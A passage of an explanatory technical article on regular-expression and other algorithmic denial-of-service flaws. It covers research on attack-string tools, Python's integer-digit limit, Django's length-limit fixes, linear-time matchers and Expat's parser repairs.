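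A string that is slow to match in isolation must also reach the pattern in the running program. In the XML example, two earlier checks could alter the text or end the function before the slow match. The researchers' tool, PufferDoS, traces the calls that lead from a library's public functions to the pattern and tests whether functions along the way pass the attack string on unchanged. It then runs the program, records the conditions the input must meet, and uses a constraint solver to find a version of the string that meets them all. This method, called concolic execution, usually works poorly with regular expressions because the solver has to consider everything they could match. PufferDoS avoids much of that work by analyzing only what happens to one particular string.

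### What the average hides

Xu and colleagues compared PufferDoS with RENGAR, a tool from 2023, on patterns from real programs. They started with 131,701 patterns, ran five detectors on them and confirmed by timing that 17,962 were vulnerable. For each of these, they measured how long each tool's attack string had to be to delay Python's matcher by 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds.

| Delay | Average extra length that RENGAR needed | Patterns for which PufferDoS needed less text, ignoring near-ties |
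|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 97 times | 92.8% |
| 1 s | 1,128 times | 92.7% |
| 10 s | 3,872 times | 93.7% |

For most patterns, however, RENGAR's string was only about three times as long. A few extreme cases greatly raise the averages. At a delay of 1 second, the largest ratios reach about a million. If 899 patterns had a ratio of 3 and one had a ratio of a million, the average would be about 1,100.

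The percentages also overstate PufferDoS's advantage because they leave out patterns for which the two lengths differed by less than 5%. Xu and colleagues examined 300 patterns by hand. PufferDoS needed less text for 183 of them (61%) and more for 9, and the other 108 were near-ties.

Nearly all of the average gain came from one kind of pattern, in which two neighbouring loops match the same text and whatever the pattern requires between them.

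| Kind of pattern | Number in the sample | Average extra length that RENGAR needed for 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5 | 1% |
| Neighbouring loops that accept the same text | 133 | 4,806 times |
| Other polynomial patterns | 162 | 1.5 times |

The most extreme ratios rose from about 100,000 at 0.1 seconds to a million at 1 second and ten million at 10 seconds. This growth in proportion to the delay suggests that RENGAR's string took only linear time, so ten times the delay required ten times the text, and that it probably caused hardly any backtracking. The largest ratios would then mostly reflect RENGAR's failures, and an attacker who already has a working string is unlikely to be able to shorten it a thousandfold.

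The average is therefore a poor basis for choosing a limit. Suppose a developer times a known attack string and calculates the longest text that stays within the time budget. If a better string causes the same delay at a third of the length, the limit must be a third as high. Otherwise, an attacker can take up 9 times the time budget with a quadratic pattern and 27 times with a cubic one. Dividing the calculated limit by three would be enough for a typical pattern.

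No practical safety factor covers the extreme cases, because dividing a limit of 1,000 characters by 3,872 leaves less than one character. Deriving the limit from the pattern's exponent is safer, and the exponent can be worked out by checking how many of the pattern's loops can match the same text. If the running time of the XML check grows with the fourth power of the input length, keeping it within 0.1 seconds allows only about 56 characters. That is probably too few to recognise a document, so the library would need a different pattern.

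### Known and new flaws in Python projects

Xu and colleagues also tested their tool on ReDoS flaws others had reported in Python projects. They found 51 CVE records from the previous five years, 31 of which had a public attack string. An attack counted as successful if it caused a delay of more than 10 seconds with less than 100 KB of text. PufferDoS succeeded on 30 of the 31 flaws, RENGAR on 24, and the public strings on 28. Of the three public strings that failed, two were too long and one repeated the wrong piece of text.

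These results show that the flaws are real, but they provide little evidence about how well the limits of common web servers work against them. The permitted 100 KB is about twelve times the 8 KB that nginx accepts in headers, and some of the 30 successful attacks may need most of that 100 KB.

To look for new flaws, the researchers chose 100 popular Python projects at random. They removed those that process no outside input or use no regular expressions, which left 38. The detectors found 95 vulnerable patterns in 12 of these projects, including numpy, a numerical library, and langchain, which developers use to build LLM agents.

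| Attack strings | Method of getting them through the program | Patterns exploited, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| RENGAR | Conventional concolic execution | 34 |
| RENGAR | PufferDoS | 45 |
| PufferDoS | PufferDoS | 59 |

Better strings thus account for 14 of the 59 successes. The other 45 patterns were also exploitable with RENGAR's strings, and the conventional method missed 11 of them only because it could not find a path through the program. By the time Xu and colleagues submitted their paper, developers of six projects had confirmed 21 of the flaws.

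Attackers could not have exploited 30 of the remaining 36 patterns. User text could not reach 21 of them. For example, five of numpy's patterns read only the version of the computer's processor. Filters or other safeguards, such as the linear-time matcher in parts of python-markdown, prevented the slow match in the other 9. The last 6 were too complicated for the tool to analyse, so they may still be exploitable.

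About a third of the detectors' warnings were therefore false alarms, which supports Bhuiyan and colleagues' complaint about studying patterns in isolation. The 59 successes don't fully answer that complaint. Where developers had not said which functions receive outside text, PufferDoS treated any public function that accepts text as a possible entry point, but a service that calls the function may already limit the length of the text it passes on. The paper's reviewers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also thought Xu and colleagues had offered too little direct evidence, about attackers or developers, for the claim that existing attack strings are too long to be practical.

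### Popular websites in 2018

Staicu and Pradel (2018), in *Freezing the Web*, found 25 previously unknown flaws in popular JavaScript modules. To test live services, they guessed how web servers would use those modules and wrote requests based on those guesses. Of 2,846 popular websites, 339, or about 12%, had at least one of the flaws. A single request could block a vulnerable site for several seconds, and sometimes for much longer.

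The vulnerable patterns processed request headers, so the server's header limit matters. Bhuiyan and colleagues list an input length of 82,000 characters and a threshold of 5 seconds for this study. If a quadratic pattern needed all 82,000 characters to cause a 5-second delay, a limit of 8,192 characters would have reduced the delay to about 0.05 seconds. The study is good evidence that popular sites were running slow patterns on text sent by strangers, but it doesn't show that attackers can get around an 8 KB limit.

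The count is also eight years old and depends on which module versions sites used then. Bhuiyan and colleagues add that guessing a site's software from outside is unreliable, so researchers can report flaws that aren't there and miss real ones.

### Published input rules in 2022

In *Exploiting Input Sanitization for Regex Denial of Service*, Barlas, Du and Davis used the patterns that services publish, so they did not have to guess what software a site was running. A web form, for instance, may contain a pattern for valid email addresses so that the browser can point out a mistake before sending the form. Many services also publish a description of their API, the interface through which other programs use them, with a pattern for each field. The researchers assumed that the server applies the same patterns when the text arrives.

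| | Web forms | APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Domains examined | 696 | 475 |
| Domains that published patterns | 272 | 83 |
| Domains with a superlinear pattern | 6 | 11 |
| Domains that responded slowly to probes | 0 | 6 |

The researchers sent at most one request a second and stopped if a response took more than 5 seconds, to avoid causing an outage. They chose attack strings that took between 0.2 and 3 seconds to process on their own computer. Each test compared five requests containing an attack string with five containing random text of the same length. If the median response to the attack strings was at least 1 second slower than to the random text, they concluded that the server was running the pattern on a vulnerable matcher.

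The researchers also directly observed length limits at work at one large provider, which had 31 subdomains with superlinear patterns. They judged 13 of these subdomains safe. Eleven of the 13 had only low-complexity patterns, which are slow only on long inputs, and returned error messages saying the probes were too long. The attack strings caused no measurable delay compared with random text of the same length, so these servers probably checked the length before running the pattern.

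Ten other subdomains of the same provider responded slowly. Barlas and colleagues suggest that different parts of a large company may follow different policies. Five of the ten were slow on low-complexity patterns, and a length limit like the one on the eleven safe subdomains would probably have protected them. Six of the ten were slow on high-complexity patterns, which need much less text, so the same limit might not have been low enough.

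Eleven subdomains of one company are a small sample, and they may share code. The absence of slow web forms is not strong evidence of safety either, because a server may apply patterns that it does not publish. A length limit in a web form does not protect the server unless the server also checks the length. For example, a form can tell the browser to accept at most 12 characters, but an attacker can send a request without using the form.

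These studies measured how long the attacker's own request took. Of the papers that Bhuiyan and colleagues reviewed, only one measured how much an attack slowed the service for other users. Researchers therefore still know little about how much a length limit helps those users.

### How developers repair slow patterns

Developers who learn that a pattern is slow have three main options: rewrite the pattern, shorten the text before matching it, or replace the pattern with ordinary parsing code, as Stack Overflow did after its outage. Davis and colleagues found that developers preferred to rewrite the pattern, even if they had seen examples of all three options.

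One likely reason is that setting a length limit means deciding which texts users may send, and the developer of a library often can't know that. A rewritten pattern can, in principle, accept exactly the same texts as before. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also repaired their patterns after Barlas and colleagues reported the slow responses. The four studies of automatic repair in the review by Bhuiyan and colleagues also focus on changing the pattern. Some of the repair tools derive a new pattern from examples of text it should and should not match, so if the examples are incomplete, the repair may also be incomplete.

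Length limits may still be common in code that nobody has reported as vulnerable. Barlas and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Davis and others that developers often use length checks to protect low-complexity patterns. This is compatible with a preference for rewriting, since a program with a suitable limit may never need a repair.

The length of an attack string also affects whether developers fix a flaw. Xu and colleagues say that developers tend to ignore attacks that need very long text or cause less than 10 seconds of delay. They cite a flaw in debug, a JavaScript logging module, that has a severity score of 5.3 out of 10. An attacker needs 50,000 characters to block a program for about 2 seconds. With quadratic growth, a limit of 8,192 characters would reduce the delay to about 0.05 seconds. The low priority is reasonable for a service with such a limit, but library developers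 can't assume that every service has one.

Rewriting a pattern is difficult for developers who don't understand why it is slow. In *Improving Developers' Understanding of Regex Denial of Service Tools through Anti-Patterns* (2022), Hassan and colleagues describe typical forms of vulnerable pattern and strategies for fixing them. All the developers in a trial with 20 participants applied the descriptions effectively by hand. In another trial, nine developers used automatic tools with and without the added explanations. Their median rating of how well they understood a proposed fix rose from "very weakly" to "very strongly" when they had the explanations. Both trials were small and measured understanding rather than whether the developers' own programs became safer.

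The fix strategies follow from a theory that a pattern is vulnerable only if the number of ways it can match a text grows without bound. A developer can prevent this growth by putting a length limit inside the pattern. With the pattern `a*a*`, a matcher makes 501,501 attempts before it rejects 1,000 a's followed by a b. Limiting each loop to 20 a's, written `a{0,20}a{0,20}` in most matchers, allows at most 21 × 21 = 441 combinations from one starting position, however long the text is. Such a limit works badly for nested loops. The pattern `(a{1,20}){1,20}` also has a fixed maximum, but that maximum is about 10²⁶ combinations.

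## How do libraries choose their limits, and what do the limits break?

If a standard sets a maximum length, as it does for domain names, a library's developers can adopt it, and the limit will reject only invalid text. Many kinds of text have no such maximum. For these, developers can set the limit at the longest input the parser can process within a time budget, or pick a round number well above the lengths people normally send.

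Django, a Python framework for building websites, limits language codes to a round 500 characters. Browsers send these codes, such as `en-gb`, to tell a site what languages the user reads. According to a comment in Django's *Fixed CVE-2024-39614*, the limit is about ten times the length of the longest example on the relevant page of MDN, a reference site for web developers. Such a limit is unlikely to affect legitimate users, but whether it is low enough to stop an attack depends on how quickly processing time grows with input length.

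A limit based only on timing, by contrast, may reject text that people need. Python's developers had to weigh both concerns when they limited the length of integers in 2022.

### Why Python stops at 4,300 digits

A Python integer can have any number of digits. CPython, the standard version of Python, stores integers in binary, so it has to convert them whenever a program reads a number from decimal text or prints one. The simplest way to read a number is:

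```
value = 0
for each digit d:
    value = value × 10 + d
```

Each multiplication goes through all the digits read so far, so converting n digits takes about n²/2 steps. Handling several digits at once speeds up the conversion by a constant factor, but the time still grows quadratically. Ubuntu's *CVE-2020-10735* (2022) gives 50 milliseconds for 100,000 digits and 5 seconds for a million, which fits quadratic growth.

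Nobody knows a linear-time method for converting decimal text. Hexadecimal text avoids the problem because each digit stands for exactly four bits, so a program can put those bits in place without changing the others. Python therefore exempts hexadecimal, octal and binary text from the limit, according to *Built-in Types* in its documentation.

Since September 2022, Python has raised an error when a program tries to read or print a decimal integer of more than 4,300 digits. The developer who proposed the original limit of 2,000 digits explains in a forum thread, *Int/str conversions broken in latest Python bugfix releases*, that the number was easy to remember and more than enough for a 4,096-bit encryption key, which has about 1,230 digits. But the test suites of NumPy and some other popular projects failed, so the developers raised the limit to 4,300. In a separate draft in *gh-95778*,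 Heimes set the limit at 5,000 and pointed out that the number of protons in the observable universe has only 80 digits. This is a weak argument for any particular limit, because mathematicians use large integers for much more than counting objects.

According to a comment in CPython's source code, reading a 4,300-digit number takes 125 microseconds and printing it takes 311. Some users thought the 4,300-digit limit far too strict, and one noticed no delay below about a million digits. By Ubuntu's timings, a budget of 0.1 seconds per number would allow about 141,000 digits, but an attacker can put many numbers in one request. The table shows the worst case for a request containing three million digits, calculated from the same timings.

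| Limit in digits | Time for one number of maximum length | Time for the whole request |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 0.00009 s | 0.06 s |
| 43,000 | 0.009 s | 0.65 s |
| 141,000 | 0.1 s | 2.1 s |
| None | 45 s | 45 s |

Another participant in the thread also worked out that the total time grows in proportion to the limit. In his answers to common questions, the Python developer Neil Schemenauer (nascheme, 2022) added that a limit ten times as high would help only slightly more programs. He expected the few programs that need very long integers to need widely varying lengths, so no single default would suit them all.

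### A check that came too late

The first version of the patch checked the length too late, as Python's domain-name code did. CPython cannot count a binary number's decimal digits until it has converted the number to decimal, so the patch did all the quadratic work of conversion before it counted the digits and raised the error.

Mark Dickinson added a quick check that estimates a number's length before converting it to decimal. CPython usually stores an integer in blocks of 30 bits, and each bit is worth about 0.301 decimal digits, so the number of blocks gives the approximate length. The check is slightly loose so that it never rejects a number within the limit. At the default limit of 4,300 digits, it lets through numbers of up to 4,335 digits, and an exact count after the conversion rejects any that are over the limit.

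Python does not always seem to check the exact digit count. In *sys.set_int_max_str_digits limit is not enforced for large integers*, bell-bot set the limit to 100,000 in Python 3.12 and could still print numbers of up to 100,424 digits. At that setting, Dickinson's formula allows 11,120 blocks, or 333,600 bits, which can hold numbers of up to 100,424 digits. The extra digits add less than 1% to the quadratic running time, so the limit still protects against attacks.

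### What users of large integers objected to

The new limit arrived without advance notice in bug-fix releases for Python 3.7 to 3.10. Oscar Benjamin opened the forum thread the next day. His main example was SymPy, an algebra library in which 10,003 lines contain `int(`. Any of these calls might now fail on a large number.

A program can change the limit with `sys.set_int_max_str_digits()`, and a user can set it before Python starts with a command-line option or the environment variable `PYTHONINTMAXSTRDIGITS`. A value of 0 removes the limit, and the lowest nonzero value is 640 digits. The setting applies to the whole Python interpreter, so if SymPy removed the limit, it would also remove it for every other library in the same program. Restoring the limit after each conversion is unreliable, because another thread may be converting a number at the same moment. Benjamin pointed out that libraries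 have no function to call for the old behaviour, even though anyone who wanted a limit could already have written one in three lines.

The limit also broke `print(10**10000)`, which now raises an error. A participant who knew of affected courses reported that students could no longer do an exercise on the digits of 4 raised to the power 5⁶, a number with 9,408 digits. Python cannot load source code that contains a decimal integer over the limit, although the programmer can rewrite the number in hexadecimal. According to the bug report *_pydecimal*, one version of the decimal module in Python's own library could no longer convert large integers.

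Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, declined to apply the fix to its copies of Python because it could break existing programs. It holds developers responsible for slow conversion if they pass unchecked text to `int()`. A program could therefore work with Ubuntu's copy of an older Python and fail with the official release.

### The case for the limit

Python's developers answered that nobody could check every call. In *CVE-2020-10735*, Gregory Smith (gpshead, 2022) listed web requests, JSON and log messages among the places where programs convert numbers from strangers. A member of Python's security team wrote that such a call can be buried deep inside a library that reads JSON or request headers. Asking every library to add its own check would have produced thousands of separate vulnerability reports, and users could never have been sure that all their libraries were safe. Many parsing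 libraries already handled the error that Python raises for invalid numbers, so they would often reject a number over the new limit in the same way.

Smith saw the 10,003 lines in SymPy as evidence for a default limit. Without one, developers would have to examine all such lines in every project, and do so again whenever the code changed. A default limit requires changes only to the few programs that need huge decimal numbers.

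One critic objected that Python does not limit other quadratic operations. Converting a string of 5,000 nines to an integer took 112 microseconds, while searching the same string with the regular expression `9*8$` took 24 milliseconds, about 200 times as long. Both operations grow at the same rate, but the risks differ because almost every program that handles outside data converts numbers, while a slow pattern can be exploited only if a programmer has written one.

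Others worried that attackers could exploit the error itself. If a program stores one user's huge number and later tries to log it during another user's request, the second request fails. Defenders of the limit replied that the case was contrived and that a failed request doesn't use up the processor. The error can still deny someone service, but only in requests that use that number, while a long calculation can delay everyone's requests.

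The case for the limit is weaker when programs print numbers than when they read them. In *Lengthy numbers*, Benjamin (2024) observed that people mostly run into the limit when printing, and that the danger there is harder to see. Smith's 2022 example was a program that reads a huge hexadecimal number, which takes linear time, and then logs it in decimal. The attack works only on programs that do both, so fewer are likely to be vulnerable. The limit also misses some conversions. In a timing from the thread, converting 100,000 digits of text to Python's Decimal type and then to an integer took 854 milliseconds, and the limit did not stop it.

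Much of the dispute was about the lack of an alternative function rather than the default. Smith agreed that a setting for a single block of code would be useful, but thought it was too large a change for a security fix. In August 2026, Python's documentation still described only a global limit.

### Django's repeated fixes

Django's developers have repeatedly had to add length limits, usually for particular kinds of text. In 2023 they fixed CVE-2023-36053 in the code that checks email and web addresses. According to Django's announcement, a regular expression could become slow on an address with very many domain labels. Django now rejects email addresses over 320 characters and web addresses over 2,048 before it runs the regular expression. The email limit follows the standards, which allow 64 characters before the @ sign and 255 after it, while the web address limit is a convention.

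The flaw in language codes, CVE-2024-39614, came from how Django searches for a substitute when a site does not support the requested code. For `zh-hant-tw`, it tries `zh-hant` and then `zh`. An attacker can send `en-` repeated 30,000 times, which is 90,000 characters. The shorter versions of this code total about 1.35 billion characters. Django already had a 500-character limit on the header in which browsers list their languages, but other code could pass a longer value straight to the search. The 2024 patch applies the same limit at the start of the search function, which reduces the total to about 41,000 characters.

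According to Django's *Archive of security issues*, the developers fixed another denial-of-service flaw in August 2026, this time in `check_for_language()`, which also handles language codes.

Redirects caused a similar series of problems. Python's function for splitting a web address into its parts also normalises the Unicode characters in it, which is slow on Windows. CVE-2025-64458 concerned Django's redirect responses. If a site builds the new address from text a visitor supplied, the visitor can fill it with a very large number of Unicode characters. The fix limits the address's length before Django splits it. The patch is labelled a follow-up to CVE-2025-27556, so the earlier fix had not covered this case.

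The slow function turned up again in 2026 in Django's form field for web addresses, which called it only to check whether the user had typed a scheme such as `https`. Django fixed this vulnerability, CVE-2026-25673, by replacing the call with a simpler test. Django's developers do not control the Python function, so they have to protect each place that calls it and can easily miss one.

### Rejecting or truncating

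A program that receives over-long text can reject it or cut it to the maximum length. Django does both with language codes. Normally it cuts a long code at the last hyphen within the first 500 characters and continues the search. This is harmless because Django would try shorter versions anyway, and no site supports a language whose code has 500 characters. In the patch's test, `en-` repeated 30,000 times still gives English.

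When a caller asks for an exact match, Django raises an error instead of shortening an overlong code, because the shortened code would be a different code. It also raises an error if the first 500 characters contain no hyphen at which to cut. This created a small compatibility problem. The function already raised a LookupError for an unsupported language, but it raises a ValueError for excessive length, so a program that handles only LookupError fails on the new error.

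Truncating long input before the slow processing step limits running time as effectively as rejecting it, but it can make two parts of a program read the same text differently. Suppose a website filters scripts out of comments. If the filter examines only the first 10,000 characters but the site publishes the whole comment, an attacker can put a script after 10,000 harmless characters. The filter misses the script, and visitors' browsers run it.

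The same thing can happen if a database shortens text when storing it. Suppose an attacker registers the user name `admin` followed by 20 spaces and an x. The sign-up page compares the full name with existing ones and finds no match. The database then keeps only the first 20 characters, which are `admin` and 15 spaces. If it ignores trailing spaces when comparing names, it treats the attacker's account as `admin`.

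If the program rejects the text, no later step receives it and the user learns that something went wrong. A program that truncates the text instead has to use the shortened version in every later step, and it should cut at a boundary that has meaning in the format, such as the hyphen Django uses.

Truncation makes no sense for integers, because the first 4,300 digits of a 5,000-digit number form a number about 10⁷⁰⁰ times smaller. Python's developers considered other ways to print large integers, and one member of the security team would have preferred not to raise an error. The others decided against this because a program that prints a number and reads it back should get the same number.

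### Units and settings

Two components with the same numeric limit can accept different inputs if they measure length in different units. In UTF-8, 200 copies of `ö` take 400 bytes, so they fit a 255-character limit in a web form but exceed a 255-byte limit in the database behind it. If the database truncates the text instead of rejecting it, it may cut a character in half and leave invalid text. Limits on related components therefore need the same unit, ideally the one that determines the running time. Python's integer limit, for example, counts only digits and ignores a minus sign and the underscores that Python allows between digits, so the text can be almost twice as long as the limit.

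The program also has to measure the length itself instead of relying on the length the sender states. In CVE-2026-5766, an attacker could get past Django's limit on files held in memory by understating a request's length or not stating it. The Django project reminded users that it expects them to set a limit on the web server as well.

A fixed limit works well for language codes because hardly anyone needs a code that exceeds it. People's needs vary much more for integers, so an adjustable limit is reasonable, but someone then has to decide who may adjust it. A defender of Python's global setting compared it to a firewall, which a library should not be able to bypass without the user's approval. On this view, a library that needs huge integers should tell its users to change the setting. But the change weakens protection for the whole program, so a web service that removes the limit for one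 algebra library also removes it for the code that reads requests from strangers.

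## When is a better algorithm preferable to a length limit?

A length limit restricts how much text reaches a slow algorithm but leaves the algorithm in place. Developers can instead replace the algorithm, as Python's developers did when they moved one search out of a loop in the domain-name decoder. They then don't have to decide how long a legitimate text may be. A better algorithm matters most for regular expressions, because a pattern that takes exponential time to match can be slow on 30 characters, and few useful limits are that low.

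### Following every possibility at once

A backtracking matcher follows one route through the pattern at a time. Ken Thompson's algorithm of 1968 follows all of them together. It keeps a set of states, the places in the pattern that the text read so far could have led to, and updates the whole set at each character:

```
states = the places where the pattern can start
for each character in the text:
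    states = every place reachable from states by reading that character
accept the text if states includes the end of the pattern
```

A backtracking matcher rejects the text `aaab` for the pattern `a*a*` after 10 attempts. Thompson's method keeps a set of all the states the matcher could be in, and after each `a` that set contains both loops. Neither loop can read the `b`, so the set becomes empty and the matcher rejects the text. Matching two `a`s in the left loop and one in the right leads to the same state at the same point in the text as matching one and then two, so the method doesn't need to try them separately.

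If the pattern has m states, the set never holds more than m, and a text of n characters takes at most about m × n steps. The pattern `(aa*)*` needs three states, so 30 a's followed by a b take fewer than 100 steps instead of a billion attempts. If a match can begin anywhere in the text, the matcher adds the starting state to the set at each character, so it never has to go back. On the 20,000 white-space characters that brought down Stack Overflow, the matcher would have taken tens of thousands of steps instead of 200 million.

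The method does not support some features of modern regular expressions. In the pattern `(a*)a*b\1`, the backreference `\1` stands for whatever text the parentheses matched. After reading `aaab`, the parentheses may have matched anything from no a's to three. All four possibilities lead to the same state, but each requires different text to follow, and a set of states does not record that difference. Matchers of this type usually also leave out look-around, which tests the text before or after a position without including it in the match.

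Cox (2010) announced RE2, an open-source matcher that works this way, in *Regular Expression Article #3*. Three years earlier, he had published an article explaining how simple and fast the method could be. Moving an existing program to such a matcher takes some care. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite a study of eight programming languages in which 25% of patterns differed in meaning or speed between languages.

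### Remembering failures

Memoization keeps the backtracking matcher but stores its failures. If the matcher has failed from a given state and text position, it would fail from there again, so it can skip the second attempt.

On `aaab`, the left loop of `a*a*` first takes all three a's, and the matcher fails at the b. It records that the right loop fails after the third a. When it later gives two a's to the left loop and the third to the right, it reaches the same state and position, finds the record and goes no further. Recording failures reduces the number of attempts from 10 to 4. For 30 a's, the number falls from 496 to 31, and for `(aa*)*` it falls from more than a billion to 31.

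A pattern with m states and a text of n characters give about m × n combinations of state and position, which limits the running time but also determines the size of the table. With 100 states and a million characters, the table needs 100 million entries, or 12.5 megabytes at one bit each. If a server matches 1,000 such texts at once, the tables take up 12.5 gigabytes. Thompson's method stores only the current set of states, at most 100 in this example, however long the text is.

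Davis and colleagues proposed selective memoization, which saves memory by recording failures for only some states. According to Bhuiyan and colleagues, Ruby's developers adopted the technique in 2022 but chose to record failures for every state, even though this requires a larger table.

Backreferences cause difficulty here too, because a failure after the parentheses matched two a's doesn't mean the matcher would fail if they had matched three. *Efficient Matching with Memoization for Regexes with Look-around and Atomic Grouping* (Fujinami and Hasuo, 2024) presents a form of memoization that keeps the running time linear for regexes with atomic groups (which prevent the matcher from reconsidering part of a match) and look-around.

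### Which languages have defences?

Bhuiyan and colleagues examined the standard matchers of nine languages as they stood in 2024.

| Language | Defence | On by default |
|---|---|---|
| Go, Rust | Thompson-style matcher | Yes |
| Ruby | Memoization and an optional time limit (2022) | Memoization only |
| Java | Limited storage of earlier results (2016) | Yes |
| JavaScript in Node.js | Additional Thompson-style matcher (2020) | No |
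| C# | Time limit (2012), additional linear-time matcher (2022) | No |
| PHP | Limits on the number of steps | Yes |
| Perl | Storage of earlier results, limits on the number of steps | Yes |
| Python | None | |

Only Go and Rust were rated as safe. In Node.js, developers have to turn on the new matcher, and patterns with features such as backreferences still go to the old one. Ruby's memoization does not cover such patterns either.

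The researchers then tested 500 patterns that detection tools had classed as exponential and 500 classed as polynomial, on matchers from before and after the changes, with the optional defences turned on. The number of slow patterns fell substantially. Exponential cases disappeared in C# and JavaScript but remained in Ruby and Java, and polynomial cases remained in JavaScript and Java. Many of the remaining cases in JavaScript and Ruby probably use features that the new methods don't support. The researchers also counted a pattern as exponential if fewer than 500 repetitions caused a five-second delay, so they could have counted some polynomial patterns with an exponent of 4 as exponential.

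Python was still vulnerable in the 2026 experiments by Xu and colleagues, who slowed its matcher with nearly 18,000 patterns from real programs.

The new code was fairly small. Node.js's new matcher was 1,558 lines, about a tenth the size of the old one, and Ruby's two defences took 1,100 lines. C#'s linear-time matcher took 5,417 lines, and the research behind it took two papers.

### When m is large

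A pattern can need many more states than it has characters. In a bounded repetition such as `a{1000}`, the number in braces is how many times the item must occur. This pattern is seven characters long, but a matcher needs about 1,000 states to keep count.

Fast matchers such as RE2 avoid most of this work by caching each set of states they meet, along with the set that each character leads to, so reading a character usually takes a single lookup. *Counting in Regexes Considered Harmful* (Turoňová, Holík and colleagues, 2022) showed how to make the cache useless.

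The pattern `.*a.{100}`, for example, looks for an `a` followed by 100 more characters. The matcher has to track which of the last 101 characters were `a`, and there are 2¹⁰¹ possible combinations. If an attacker keeps varying the positions of the `a`s, the input keeps producing combinations that are not in the matcher's cache, and the matcher may have to update about 100 states for each character. A similar pattern from Snort, a program that detects network intrusions, repeats an item 1,000 times.

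The researchers collected over 440,000 patterns that their tool could analyse. About 11% used bounded repetition, and in 8,099 of these the upper limits added up to more than 20. They built attack texts of about 50 megabytes for these 8,099 patterns:

| Matcher | Average time on random text | Patterns that took over 10 s | Patterns that took over 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| grep | 0.04 s | 1,181 | 216 |
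| RE2 | 0.14 s | 1,116 | 110 |
| Rust | 0.07 s | 295 | 96 |
| Hyperscan | 0.07 s | 3 | 0 |

Patterns without bounded repetition were mostly safe on these matchers. Backtracking matchers did much worse on the same texts. Ruby's took over 10 seconds on each of 5,440 patterns, and PHP's took that long on each of 6,289.

These attacks increase the time per character, but the total time still grows linearly with the length of the text. At 100 seconds for 50 megabytes, one megabyte takes 2 seconds and a header of 8,192 bytes takes 0.016 seconds. These attacks are therefore a minor problem for a web form but a serious one for a program that inspects all of a network's traffic. Turoňová and colleagues slowed matching in Snort and on a specialised NVIDIA network card by a few orders of magnitude.

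Some repairs for backtracking matchers can make this problem worse by adding states. Replacing `a*` with `a{0,20}` limits backtracking and adds only a few states, but `a{0,1000}` adds about a thousand.

A better algorithm exists for bounded repetition too. *Regex Matching with Counting-Set Automata* (Turoňová, Holík and colleagues, 2020) describes a matcher that stores a set of counters instead of a separate state for each count. It can increase all the counters in one step, for example by recording where each began and subtracting that from the current position. The size of the number in braces then hardly matters. However, the prototype was slower than RE2 on ordinary text, averaging 1.32 seconds on random texts compared with RE2's 0.14.

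### Long tokens in XML

Expat is a widely used XML parser. Like Python's html.parser, it accepts a document in pieces and used to reread an unfinished token, such as a tag or comment, from the start each time a new piece arrived.

Expat's *Skip parsing after repeated partials on the same token* calculates that when a token of T bytes arrives in pieces of X bytes, the parser reads (T²/X + T)/2 bytes in total. A 10-megabyte token in pieces of 4,096 bytes therefore takes about 12 billion byte reads.

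A maximum token length would have prevented this, but XML tokens can legitimately be very long. For example, a drawing in the XML-based SVG format may contain a whole photograph as the value of one attribute. Expat's developers instead changed when the parser retries. Each time it fails to complete a token, it doubles the amount of data it requires before trying again, and it returns to the original amount once a token is complete. With this change, parsing the 10-megabyte token takes fewer than 30 million byte reads.

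The developers timed test files with very long tokens, using pieces of 4,096 bytes:

| Content of the test file | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Long attribute | 15.03 s | 0.045 s |
| Long comment | 11.78 s | 0.027 s |
| Long tag | 11.71 s | 0.099 s |
| Long ordinary text | 0.019 s | 0.018 s |

Expat already parsed ordinary text quickly because it can pass the text to the program in parts. A benchmark with a normal document showed no clear change.

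Expat 2.6.0, released on 6 February 2024, fixed CVE-2023-52425. In *Expat 2.6.0 released, includes security fixes*, Pipping particularly credits Snild Dolkow for the work. According to Expat's change log (2026), programs that passed in a whole document at once were never vulnerable, and for those that passed it in pieces, the problem grew as the pieces became smaller.

As in html.parser, waiting can delay a completed token. A program can also lose data at the end of a document if it never signals to Expat that the document has ended. AlmaLinux's copy of Expat's documentation describes a function that turns off the waiting, but turning it off allows quadratic time again.

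The developers later added an exception for when the buffer is nearly full. Expat then tries to parse the token before requesting more memory, in case the request fails. Expat's *Bypass partial token heuristic when nearing full buffer* estimates that these attempts normally add at most 2n byte reads for a token of n bytes. If a program always fills exactly half of the remaining space, the total can reach n log n, which is far below n².

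### Replacing a loop with a hash table

Fixing one algorithm in a parser does not fix the others. In *Expat 2.8.1 released, CVE-2026-45186 and CVSS unreliability* (Pipping, May 2026), Expat's maintainer described another quadratic operation. An XML document can declare which attributes an element may have, and Expat compared each new attribute name with all the earlier ones. The fix looks up the name in a hash table, which normally takes about the same time however many names the table contains.

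| Attributes declared | Size of document | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.14 MB | 0.17 s | 0.03 s |
| 100,000 | 1.4 MB | 13.22 s | 0.24 s |
| 200,000 | 2.8 MB | 59.71 s | 0.49 s |
| 400,000 | 5.7 MB | 253.18 s | 1.04 s |

A limit on the number of attributes would have worked. A limit on the length of each name would not have helped, because the names were short, and a one-megabyte limit on the document would still have allowed a delay of about 7 seconds on this rather old laptop.

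The better algorithm reached users about eight months after Nick Wellnhofer reported the flaw. Expat's change log opens with a warning that the project is understaffed and has no funding. In August, Pipping's *Expat 2.8.4 released, fixes 4 vulnerabilities* announced a similar repair for attributes that appear in an element, where a hash table again replaced a loop.

### Hash-table flooding

A hash table calculates a number, called the hash, from each name and uses it to choose a slot for that name. When all names fall into one slot, as in Crosby and Wallach's 2003 attack on Perl, the program compares each new name with all the earlier ones, so n names take n(n − 1)/2 comparisons.

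In December 2011, Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde showed at a hacker congress in Berlin that the attack worked against common web platforms, including PHP, Java and ASP.NET. These platforms put the fields of a submitted form into a hash table before the website's own code could check them. A two-megabyte form can contain about 200,000 fields of 10 bytes each. If all the field names collide, the server makes about 20 billion comparisons, which take 200 seconds at the 100 million steps a second assumed earlier.

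PHP's developers quickly added a limit of 1,000 fields, which reduces the work caused by colliding field names to about 500,000 comparisons, which take about 0.005 seconds. But PHP drops any fields above the limit, so a very large form can lose data. The limit also protects only the tables that PHP builds from form fields and similar request data, so an attacker can still send colliding names in JSON or another format that the program reads into a hash table.

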